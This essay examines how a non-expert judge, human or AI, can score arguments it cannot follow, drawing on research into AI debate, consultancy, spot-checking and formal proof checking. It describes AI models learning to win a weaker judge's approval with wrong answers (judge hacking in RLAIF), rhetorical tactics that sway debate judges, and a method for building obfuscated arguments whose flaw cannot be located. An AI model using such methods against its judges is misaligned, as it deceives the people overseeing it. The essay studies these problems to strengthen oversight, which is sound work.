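# How a non-expert judge should score arguments it cannot follow

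## The judge's problem and four ways to score

People often have to judge arguments they do not understand. A jury weighing DNA statistics or a minister reading an economic forecast knows less about the subject than the person making the argument. This has become a practical problem in artificial intelligence, where people, and weaker AI models standing in for them, grade the answers of systems that know more than they do.

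A manager at a water company might have to approve a 180-page engineering report that concludes an old dam can safely hold two metres more water. The argument relies on a computer model of the dam wall and a statistical treatment of rare floods, and nobody in the room can follow it. The manager asks questions, gets answers as difficult as the report, and must sign or refuse by Friday. Signing on trust is risky. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described a healthcare report for a Canadian provincial government in which the consulting firm cited several fake studies with real researchers' names attached. To an official outside the field, these would look like any other references.

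The manager is the *judge*, the person or AI model that scores an argument and knows less about its subject than whoever makes it. The engineers are the *speaker*, the expert or AI system that makes a claim and argues for it. An argument is *opaque* when the judge cannot follow it well enough to tell whether it supports its conclusion. Opacity depends on the reader, so the same 180 pages may be routine for another dam engineer.

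A judge can make two kinds of error. Approving the higher water level when the dam cannot take it is a *false acceptance*, and refusing when the dam is sound is a *false rejection*. The two should be counted separately, because a judge can avoid either one entirely by always giving the same verdict. A manager who refuses every request, for example, never approves a bad dam. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) limits both errors in its standard for a good review. A person questions an AI model about a claim, and the review meets the standard if it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. Under the paper's rules, a review that runs out of rounds ends in rejection, so a true claim can fail just because the review was too short.

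The manager heard only one side. Researchers call this arrangement *consultancy*, in which one speaker argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. In a *debate*, two speakers argue against each other before the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared the two, using questions about science-fiction stories that the speakers had read and the judges had not. The speakers could support their claims with short verbatim quotations. Each consultant had an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer, so the judge knew from the start that a judge who simply trusted the consultant would be right half the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary use of an AI model is also structured like consultancy, since a user typically reviews one model's answer. Unlike the judges in the experiment, that user seldom knows how often the consultant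 is wrong.

### Three reasons for failing to follow

The dam report may be hard to follow because the argument needs concepts that the manager lacks, in which case no rewriting would make it understandable to the manager by Friday. Or the engineers may write badly, with undefined abbreviations, two names for one quantity and the main result in an appendix. Or they may know that the flood statistics are weak and have deliberately obscured them. In that last case they are *obfuscators*, speakers who make an argument opaque because the judge would catch the flaw in a clear version.

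These cases all look the same to the manager, who sees many more or less grammatical pages that do not add up to an argument the manager can assess. The causes can also occur together. A hard subject makes deliberate obfuscation harder to detect, and an honest engineer may write badly about a hard subject.

Research on company reports offers some evidence about what a reader can infer from how a text is written. Managers have considerable latitude over how accessible to make the narrative part of annual reports, which *Strategic complexity in disclosure* puts at roughly 80% of the content. *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (Bushee, Gow and Taylor, 2018) argues that complex language can carry complex information, whereas earlier research generally read it as a sign that managers were hiding something. The paper estimates the informative and obfuscating components separately in quarterly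 earnings calls. The informative component was associated with a smaller gap between what insiders and outsiders knew, and the obfuscating component with a larger one. Researchers can estimate this difference with data on many calls, but a manager reading a single report has no such data.

The theoretical model in *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity* (2023) gives a further reason for caution. In it, firms report middling news simply and use complex reports at both extremes, to inform investors when the news is very good and to obscure the news when it is very bad. An investor who sees a complex report can therefore infer that the news is unusual, but cannot tell from the complexity alone whether it is good or bad.

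Experiments with debates ran into the same difficulty with single phrases. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in late 2019, describes pairs of people arguing about physics puzzles before judges who did not know the physics. One puzzle concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. This argument relies on two meanings of "iceberg". If the word means the ice alone, the displacement does increase, but that does not make the tub overflow. If it means the ice together with the air, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but the displacement does not increase. Whichever step the opponent attacked, the debater could switch to the meaning that made that step correct.

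Barnes and colleagues rejected a rule that anyone who argues ambiguously loses, because honest debaters explaining unfamiliar concepts in 250 characters inevitably say ambiguous things too. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano later described another problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for false claims in which both sides know there is a flaw but neither can locate it.

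A judge who cannot tell a hard subject from obfuscation cannot apply a rule like "be lenient with hard subjects and severe with obfuscators." The manager will treat the honest engineer's report the same way as the obfuscator's unless some further work separates them.

### Four rules

There are four things a judge can do with an argument that stays opaque.

The judge can abstain by giving no score and saying it could not follow the argument. The manager sends the report back unsigned, and the decision waits or goes to someone else.

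The judge can score at the *base rate*, the share of claims of this kind that are true, which the judge knows before reading the argument. If eight in ten comparable dam reports have proved right, the manager gives this one an 80% chance of being right, whatever is in its 180 pages.

The judge can apply an *opacity penalty*, which means lowering the score because the argument was impossible to follow. The manager who would otherwise have said 80% says 60% and tells the engineers why.

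The judge can defer to somebody who knows more and adopt their verdict. The manager can adopt the engineers' own confidence or ask a second firm. If the two disagree, the manager faces what philosophers, following Alvin Goldman, call the novice/expert problem, which is how an outsider can choose between experts who disagree.

### Two jobs for one score

The manager's verdict determines how much water the dam will hold this year, and the engineers learn from it what kind of report gets approved. Every score that a speaker sees likewise guides a decision now and rewards or trains the speaker for next time. The best score for making the decision may be a bad one for rewarding or training the speaker.

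Barnes and colleagues illustrate the second job with a layperson who hires a physicist to answer physics questions. If the pay depends on how good the answers look to the layperson, it encourages lazy and incorrect answers, even from an honest physicist. Checking a result takes effort, but it earns the physicist nothing extra because the layperson cannot tell a checked answer from an unchecked one.

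The scoring in the experiment by Michael and colleagues makes the point exactly. At the end of a debate the judge states a probability for each answer. For the judge, the score is

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds),

so the judge does best by reporting an honest opinion and not dragging things out. For each debater, the score is

log₂(probability given to that debater's own answer).

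A debater who raises the judge's confidence in their answer from 50% to 90% improves their own score from −1 to about −0.15, whether the answer is true or false. The judge's score depends directly on which answer is true, but the debater's depends on it only through the judge's ability to recognise the truth, which an opaque argument takes away.

This incentive is weaker for human experts. An engineer has a professional conscience, could lose their licence, and receives perhaps a few dozen verdicts of this importance in a career. An AI model in training may receive a score for every answer it produces, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to earn high predicted ratings. Michael and colleagues argue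 that if the raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, this method will train models merely to sound truthful. They designed their consultancy, in which the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, as a worst case of this kind of training.

Developers can also replace the human rater with an AI judge, which makes the effect easy to measure. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems with a smaller model as its judge. They sampled the judge eight times on each solution and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so six votes out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. They used the correct answers only for monitoring, not for training. When the model had no opponent, its rewards kept rising but its accuracy peaked early and then fell, because it was learning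 to produce wrong solutions that this judge would accept.

This is *judge hacking*, in which a model learns to win the judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of being right. In mathematics, developers can detect it with an answer key. But the tasks for which they most need a judge, such as open-ended research or summaries of very long documents, usually have no answer key, and Kenton and colleagues stress that nobody can then tell when training should have stopped. They deliberately made the judge weaker than the model it scored because they expect developers to use each generation of models to oversee the next. Under that plan, the judge would normally be unable to fully follow the model it scores.

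### The original proposal for AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using debate against this problem in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One agent's win is the other's loss. The paper compares this with Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but a second copy of the program can answer it, the first can reply, and at the end of the game the novice need only count the score. The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and the paper says that experiments must settle whether this holds in a given setting. It also gives a mathematical analogy. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, too many for the judge to check. She must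 also give the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. In general, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can verify a supplied solution to any problem in the class NP, whereas perfectly played debates before the same judge settle every problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe to be a far larger class. The paper's one experiment was small. An image classifier that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to its lie in advance, the classifier was correct 88.9% of the time.

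Irving and colleagues recognized that the judge might not understand the debate. They imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics the judge had never met. The debaters would narrow the dispute to one inference, and a judge with some grasp of logic might see that the conclusion followed from premises both sides accepted, without knowing what half the words meant. They expected this to make readers uneasy, and the unease is justified because a statement can look like plain logic and still hide a flaw in one of the unfamiliar words. They also wrote that "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." For questions that a debate could not resolve, they wanted judges to reward an agent that admitted ignorance, provided it could also defend the admission against its opponent. Without that condition, an agent could win every debate by claiming that nobody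 can know the answer.

The original framework also had a mathematical gap, because it assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real debater could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) pointed this out and presented protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more computation.

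### The order of the work

Whether there is one speaker or two, a judge does best to work in a set order. It first finds out whether it has followed the argument, because a judge that wrongly feels sure it has will never use any of the four rules. Next it checks whatever parts it can, since each part it settles leaves less to guess about. A *critic*, a second speaker who comments on the first one's answer instead of offering its own, can then point to places the judge would not have thought to check. The judge scores what it still cannot follow by choosing among abstaining, the base rate, a penalty and deference, with both jobs of the score in mind. Finally, the rule itself needs testing on planted nonsense and planted sound work, and against speakers who have trained to beat it.

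## Finding out whether you have followed the argument

For about fifty years, psychologists have shown people lectures, abstracts and sayings that are partly or wholly meaningless, and many of those people were satisfied with them. A judge may therefore rarely apply a rule that starts with "if I did not understand".

### Audiences that approved of nonsense

In the best known of these experiments, which Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published in 1973, an actor with a distinguished manner and an invented biography lectured as "Dr. Fox" on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". Armstrong (1980) says in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* that the lecture consisted of double talk, false logic, contradictions and references to unrelated subjects. Fox gave it three times, with half an hour for discussion, to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists,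 social workers, educators and administrators. None of them realised it was nonsense. More than 90% said it had stimulated their thinking, although Walker points out that nobody asked them whether they had understood it.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original film to university students. In some versions they left out the grand introduction or warned students that people tend to agree with questionnaire statements, and one class had already studied game theory. The ratings stayed high in every case. They then asked the missing question, whether the students had learned anything, and almost all said no, according to Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*. The students had enjoyed the lecture but knew it was empty, and perhaps the 1973 audiences knew this too.

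This result is the most encouraging for a judge because it suggests that a direct question can reveal a failure that a general rating misses. But the lecture was nonsense from beginning to end, whereas someone who read a dam report with 170 sound pages and ten bad ones would learn a good deal and could truthfully say so.

Approval is harder to interpret when part of an argument makes sense. Discover magazine reprinted the abstract of a follow-up experiment in which 207 students watched lectures that varied in liveliness and in how much content they covered, then rated them and took a 26-item test. The ratings reflected the amount of content only when the delivery was dull, while test scores rose with both content and liveliness. A judge would still have needed the test to find out how much the students had learned.

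In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) added a meaningless sentence to otherwise clear text. The 200 participants, all with postgraduate degrees, read the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one about food sharing in the Torres Strait and one about finding work after prison. Eriksson added the sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. It mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and gave an equation adapted from a paper on reaction times, whose symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher on average. The increase was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences and 13.9 among those with other degrees, such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference too small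 to be meaningful. Having read more than a hundred research reports did not reduce the effect.

An effect of 4.7 points is modest when individual differences have a standard deviation of 21, and an equation would not rescue a bad paper. Still, a sentence that nobody could make sense of should have lowered the abstract's score.

Irrelevant neuroscience works in much the same way. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) took 18 psychological findings and wrote a good explanation for each, plus a bad one that only restated the finding. Some readers saw these with an added remark about brain scans that explained nothing. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. The remark raised ratings of the bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class.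 It did not raise them among 48 experts, who found the good explanations less satisfying with the remark. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that people who compared explanations directly generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience.

Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (2014), Scurich and Shniderman wrote that they had largely failed. In their own two experiments, readers found a brain study persuasive when it agreed with what they already believed and criticised the same study when it did not. *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* (2015) found little evidence for the related idea that pictures of brains are persuasive. The evidence for an effect of text is now stronger. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found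 a mild but reliable effect on laypeople.

Their own results show how easily a small study could mislead. Over several years, 887 German students rated an explanation of one finding on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation scored 0.83 on its own and 0.28 with neuroscience added, the reverse of the expected effect, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students. In a later online study with 430 people and all 18 findings, adding neuroscience raised ratings, mostly among the less expert.

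Many readers in the online study also barely distinguished real explanations from mere restatements, even though the material was not difficult. This should worry a judge more than the effect of neuroscience. On a scale from −3 to 3, real explanations averaged 0.89 and restatements 0.20. Some experienced academics gave the restatements two or three points.

In the first study of *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) had 280 undergraduates rate ten meaningless sentences that computer programs had assembled from buzzwords, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". The average rating was 2.6 out of 5, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound". The students knew from the instructions that they would be rating profundity, and the scale had no option for someone who could not work out what a sentence meant. If a grading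 form also lacks that option, a confused judge will give a middling score.

Students tended to give lower ratings if they had larger vocabularies (a correlation of −0.37) or did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer (−0.33). Pennycook and colleagues suggest that when more reflective readers can't find a meaning in a statement, they are more likely to blame the statement, while others blame themselves. The water company's manager, surrounded by engineers, has every reason to blame a lack of engineering knowledge when an argument makes no sense.

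### Prestige in place of understanding

A reader who cannot assess a statement can still assess its source. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes a study in which Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) gave people in 24 countries meaningless but impressive-sounding statements, attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. Participants rated the scientist's statements as more profound. The difference was largest among atheists, while religious participants tended to find significance in statements from both sources.

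Cooper, Bennett and Sukel found a related pattern among mock jurors in *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996). The jurors watched a scientist with either outstanding or more ordinary credentials testify in either complex or simple language. The better credentials made the witness more persuasive only when the testimony was complex, because jurors who could follow the testimony had less need to rely on credentials.

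Deferring to an expert is one of the four rules, and often a good one. It becomes a problem when a judge defers without noticing and then records the result as an assessment of the argument. If the manager thinks "these are excellent engineers, and their argument also seemed strong" when the argument seemed strong only because the engineers are excellent, the manager is counting their excellence twice.

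AI systems supply few credentials, but readers may treat their good writing as a substitute. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate the answers of several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. They also conflated criteria that the forms separated, such as correctness and relevance.

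### Manipulated debates

In most of these experiments, nobody pointed out that the material was nonsense. Debate is supposed to provide an opponent who does. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether an opponent's presence protects the judge from rhetoric.

Liu and colleagues used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each gave three speeches: an account of the scene, an argument and a rebuttal. Neither could invent evidence. The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four tactics and left the other side's speeches alone. They rewrote the truthful side as often as the mistaken one, so they could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of the truth. Including the unaltered versions,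 there were 68 debates. Each of 369 people read one debate, without seeing the story itself, and chose a suspect. Those who chose correctly earned an extra 50 cents.

Overall, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The separate estimates all pointed the same way:

| Tactic | What the manipulated side did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
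|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept tying its case to facts from the opening | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used professional-sounding terms that added nothing | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Made the same case at greater length | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of the four is statistically significant. Each is based on about 75 judges, which is too few to establish that jargon alone works, or that length works better than jargon. For the jargon condition, Liu and colleagues drew on Berrios, Hu and Vaid (2025), who studied whether technical language affects the credibility of misinformation.

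The pooled figure of 8.6 points also needs some care. It is half of a 17-point gap: the first speaker's suspect got 67% of the votes when the first speaker used a tactic and 50% when the second speaker did. In the debates without any manipulation, the first speaker's suspect got 71%. So the tactics seem to have helped the second speaker catch up, with no visible benefit to the first. But only 72 people judged the unmanipulated debates, so this asymmetry could be chance. Liu and colleagues also screened the debates, keeping a manipulation only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way. The result therefore applies to rhetoric selected because it works, which is closer to what a trained speaker would produce than to ordinary bad writing.

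The judges were poor at detecting the manipulation. About 55% of those who read a manipulated debate reported biased argument, compared with 49% of those who read an unmanipulated one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and only 11% named the tactic. Judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Familiarity with the particular tactic made no difference to whether people followed it, and people who knew detective stories well did worse than those who did not (42% correct against 58%).

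People who spotted the manipulated side were less likely to choose its suspect than those who didn't (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit (52% correct against 51%). The manipulated side accused the right person in half the debates, so distrusting it caused about as many mistakes as it prevented. A judge who learns to recognise empty jargon still has to find out whether the claim is true.

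The test was forgiving in that detective stories take no special training to understand, but harsh in that the judges could not look anything up in the story. They were right only about half the time overall, so rhetoric could easily sway them. A judge with firmer grounds for an opinion might be swayed less.

### When difficult writing counts against the author

Difficult writing can lower readers' opinion of its author. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Oppenheimer replaced words in graduate-school application essays with longer synonyms, and readers thought less of the applicants. Readers also judged an author less intelligent when they read a more complicated translation of a Descartes passage, or a text in a hard-to-read typeface. They did not hold the difficulty against the author when it had an obvious outside cause, such as a printer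 low on toner.

Armstrong's results seem to contradict this. He took the concluding sections of four management papers and wrote versions that were easier or harder to read, trying to keep the content the same. When 32 management academics rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7, they gave the easy versions lower marks. But two of the passages also had a difficult version, and in both cases the original scored highest. One passage scored 3.2 in the easy version, 3.9 in the original and 3.6 in the difficult one, and the other scored 3.7, 4.3 and 4.1. With so few raters, these gaps prove little, but they fit the idea that academics reward difficulty only up to the level usual in their field.

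Readers' expectations are therefore one likely reason for the difference, since an application essay is supposed to be clear and a journal article is expected to be hard. Another is whether the reader can see that the difficulty is unnecessary. Anyone who knows the short word can tell that the long one adds nothing, but a sociologist looking at Eriksson's equation has no simpler version to compare it with and may assume that it contributes something. The studies also had readers judge different things, and an author can seem clumsy while the research seems competent. The experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to separate these explanations.

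If the second explanation is right, irritation is an unreliable warning for a judge. An honest engineer who writes badly will irritate the manager, but a readable report with one technical step that the manager cannot evaluate will not. A capable AI model can write that kind of report on any subject.

### Tests a judge can run on itself

A judge's feeling that it has understood an argument is weak evidence that it has. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that this feeling often has little to do with whether an explanation is accurate, and that people prefer explanations that are longer or that give the phenomenon an uninformative label. So the judge needs to check its understanding with a task that it can fail.

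The task also has to test whether you followed the argument, not just whether you read it. Liu and colleagues asked their participants what had happened in the story and excluded those who answered incorrectly. A correct answer was something like "A valuable necklace went missing." The remaining participants had evidently read the debate, but about half of them still chose the wrong suspect. A manager who can report that the dam study is about raising the water level by two metres has passed the same kind of test.

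**Explaining the argument.** The judge puts the report away and writes down why each step leads to the next. There is good evidence that trying to explain something reduces false confidence. In Rozenblit and Keil's (2002) study of the "illusion of explanatory depth", people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, after trying to write out how they worked. The study tested devices rather than arguments, but the exercise carries over easily. The judge may mark its own explanation too kindly, since mere restatements scored well with readers in Väth and colleagues' study. For example, "The wall is safe because the model found acceptable stresses" only repeats the conclusion. An explanation that passes would include which loads the model applied and why those are the worst the wall will face. The test is weaker for an AI judge because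 a language model can paraphrase nonsense fluently.

**Finding a planted error.** Someone else changes a step that the conclusion depends on, for instance by replacing the largest expected flood with the average one, and the judge has to find the change. *The Illusion of Knowing* (Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein, 1982) found that many readers missed a contradiction in a text and still reported that they had understood it. An error hunt can therefore catch failures that self-ratings miss. The test needs a helper who understands the argument well enough to change a step that matters. Finding the error shows only that the judge followed that part of the argument.

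**Predicting the next step.** The judge stops before a new stage of the argument, writes down what has to come next, and then reads on to check. For example, a judge who has followed the flood statistics should expect the report to turn to how fast the spillway can release water. None of the experiments described here tried this test. A wrong prediction may not mean that the judge has failed to follow the argument, since a good argument can take a route that the reader did not foresee.

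A judge can test whether it has followed the argument by naming a finding that would overturn the conclusion and the step that finding would undermine. For example, it might say, "If the concrete is weaker than the samples suggest, the stress limits in the fourth chapter are wrong." An answer like "if the engineers made a mistake" is too vague because it would fit any report. This test also lacks direct experimental support, but a good answer gives the judge a list of things to check.

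Asking the judge directly is the easiest measure and has some of the best evidence behind it. Peer and Babad got an honest answer from students by asking whether they had learned anything, after a page of general ratings had failed to produce one. A grading form can include the question "Could you follow this, and up to what point?" separately from "Is it right?", with "I could not follow it" as an acceptable reply. The judge should answer before looking at the speaker's credentials, since the mock jurors relied on those most when the testimony was hard. It also helps to write down the page where the judge got lost. The manager who got lost on page 94, where the flood statistics begin, can still examine the 93 pages before it and ask the engineers a specific question.

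## Checking parts of an argument when the whole is out of reach

The manager who got lost on page 94 of the dam report can still check parts of it. Suppose that, according to one chapter, all 20 concrete cores drilled from the wall reached the required strength. The manager cannot test concrete, but can ask the laboratory for one core's certificate and see whether it shows the required strength. This is a *local check*, a small test that the judge can carry out on one part of an argument.

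### How many checks are enough

Zhang and colleagues worked out when a series of local checks justifies accepting a claim. A check counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the speaker says. Checking a core picked at random counts, because if one of the 20 is too weak, each pick has a 1 in 20 chance of landing on it. The engineers cannot lower that chance as long as the manager lists the cores beforehand and reads the laboratory's own certificates. Asking the engineers to explain their testing procedure does not count, because a fluent engineer could answer well even if half the cores were weak.

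The manager rejects the claim if any check fails. Each passed check adds evidence, and the manager accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a level fixed in advance. If time runs out before then, the manager rejects it.

The evidence is a number that starts at 1. If a false claim would pass a check with probability at most q, each pass multiplies the number by 1/q. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim at or below δ, the manager accepts the claim only once the number reaches 1/δ. With one weak core in 20, q is 0.95. For a δ of 5%, the number has to reach 20, which takes 59 passes, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.85% and 0.95⁵⁸ is just over 5%. The manager can look at the number after every check and stop as soon as it reaches 1/δ without weakening the guarantee. The number is not the probability that the cores are sound, which also depends on how likely that was before the checks.

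Each of the 59 checks is also a chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the manager misreads 1% of the certificates, a true claim passes every check with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%. Misreading will also occasionally let a weak core through, which raises the number of checks needed to 60. Repeating any failed check before rejecting the claim would save most true claims, provided the manager's errors are random and not the same misreading each time.

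The manager should check each core once when there are only 20. The manager will then accept a false claim at most 1% of the time and a true one about 82% of the time. Picking cores at random wastes effort on repeats. It makes more sense when the list is too long to finish, but then each pick provides little evidence. In Zhang and colleagues' example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, a reviewer who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 passes but had time for only 20.

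The numbers are this high because a single weak core makes the claim false. If the engineers had made a claim that could be false only if at least a quarter of the cores were weak, each pick would catch a false claim with probability at least 1/4, and 11 checks would be enough. The number of checks needed depends more on how many parts would have to be wrong for the claim to be false than on the length of the report.

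A well-designed check can also test more of the work than a spot check does. Suppose the engineers' software has multiplied two large tables of numbers, A and B, and reports the result as C. The manager's assistant can pick a random column of zeros and ones, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the answer with C times the same column. If any entry in C is wrong, the two answers will differ at least half the time. However large the tables are, a wrong C has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five rounds of this test, which Freivalds published in 1977.

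Most judges would rather follow their suspicions than choose what to check at random. Zhang and colleagues allow this if the judge reserves a fixed share of the checks for random picks, but only the random checks count towards the guarantee. If a fifth of the checks on the conference schedule are random, the reviewer needs 1,663 passes.

In their simulations, the judge relied on suspicion alone. A weaker AI model questioned a stronger one about its answer and could accept it, reject it or challenge whatever looked weakest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 and accepted 67% of the answers that were initially right and 15% of those that were initially wrong. On 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of Sonnet's right answers and 32% of its wrong ones, so acceptance was no longer a sign that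 an answer was right. A stronger pair did better on that exam, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 73% of GPT-5.5's right answers and 37% of its wrong ones. As one explanation for Haiku's failure, Zhang and colleagues suggest that it challenged only the claims it partly understood. A manager who checks only the readable chapters has the same weakness, and an obfuscator can exploit it by putting the flaw in the other chapters.

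Even well-chosen checks work only if someone can carry them out reliably. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a judge can have a program check a proof without reading the proof or trusting its author. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, and Lean is a widely used one. The author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks whether every step follows from the previous ones under fixed rules, and rejects the whole proof if any step does not.

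In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had proved a famous result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that the equations can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some point. The AI took a further 17 hours to translate the argument into Lean and verify it. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean all but guarantees that the proof is correct. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that OpenAI also published the Lean files, so anyone can rerun the check. Somebody who knows no fluid mechanics can now confirm that the proof is valid.

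That person would still need to know which statement the proof establishes. The official description of the problem lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them would resolve it. OpenAI's proof establishes C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. The Next Web describes the result as a fluid at rest developing a singularity, which requires such a force because a fluid at rest stays at rest unless something pushes it. If a reader took the headlines to mean that a fluid can blow up without an outside force, the certified proof would be of a different statement. Lean would not detect this misreading, because it checks the proof only against the formal statement.

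The risk grows when the speaker writes the formal statement as well as the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a system that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then proves it. A mistake in the translation could make the theorem much easier than the original problem. For instance, if the formal version contained two contradictory assumptions, anything would follow from them, and Lean would accept the proof. SiliconANGLE (2026), in an article about ten other OpenAI results with Lean proofs, notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem. This check is usually far less work than reading the proof, since it covers only the statement and its definitions. The judge should give the check to someone who does not work for the speaker.

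Lean would be of limited use to the manager because nobody can write "this dam is safe" as a theorem. The engineers could prove that the stresses stay below a limit if the concrete has a certain strength and the flood a certain size, but they could not prove mathematically that the real wall and river meet those conditions. For that, the manager would have to rely on certificates and records, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, checking what a source contains does not show that the source is right.

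### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The dam report is too informal for Lean and too long for the manager to check piece by piece. Debate was meant to solve this by having an opponent point the judge to the bad step.

In Barnes and Christiano's experiments with physics puzzles, a dishonest debater could switch between two meanings of "iceberg". Their remedy was *cross-examination*. The organisers save a copy of an AI debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant, for example whether "iceberg" includes the air inside. The copy has not seen the debate since then, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. If its answer conflicts with what the debater says later, the opponent can show the judge the inconsistency. People cannot be copied, so in the experiments a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement could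 answer instead.

Cross-examination establishes what a claim means, but it does not help an opponent who understands every claim and still cannot tell which one is false.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. A fast test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, and there is no known fast method for finding them. The honest debater runs the test, reports that RSA-2048 is not prime, and gives a two-step proof that the test is reliable:

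1. A certain lemma is true.
2. If the lemma is true, the test never wrongly reports that a number is not prime.

The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor of X or above.

If the dishonest debater's claims were all true, RSA-2048 would have no smaller prime factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of the claims is false but not which one. Anyone who could reliably tell could find the factors by repeatedly splitting the range and asking which part contains one. So the honest debater can only say, "One of your steps must be wrong, because my proof is right," and the dishonest debater can say the same in reply. If the judge asks both sides for more detail, the steps multiply, and almost every step the judge examines in either argument will be correct.

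This is the *obfuscated arguments* problem. Barnes and Christiano do not think that RSA-2048 itself would fool a judge for long. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than finding factors, so failing to find a mistake in the proof means more than failing to find one in the argument about factors. They were more worried about the physics puzzles, where they could construct a dishonest argument for every question they studied, and nothing obvious distinguished it from an honest one.

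A dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw is hard to find by starting with the answer they have to defend. They pick a related sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They then argue that the sub-claim is true and that it supports the answer, and they back each of these two arguments with further sub-claims of the same kind. After many rounds, they have either ended up defending something true or collected enough false assumptions to support the answer easily. In argument trees built this way for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, examining every claim seemed to be the only way to find the flaw. Even at the first few branches, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

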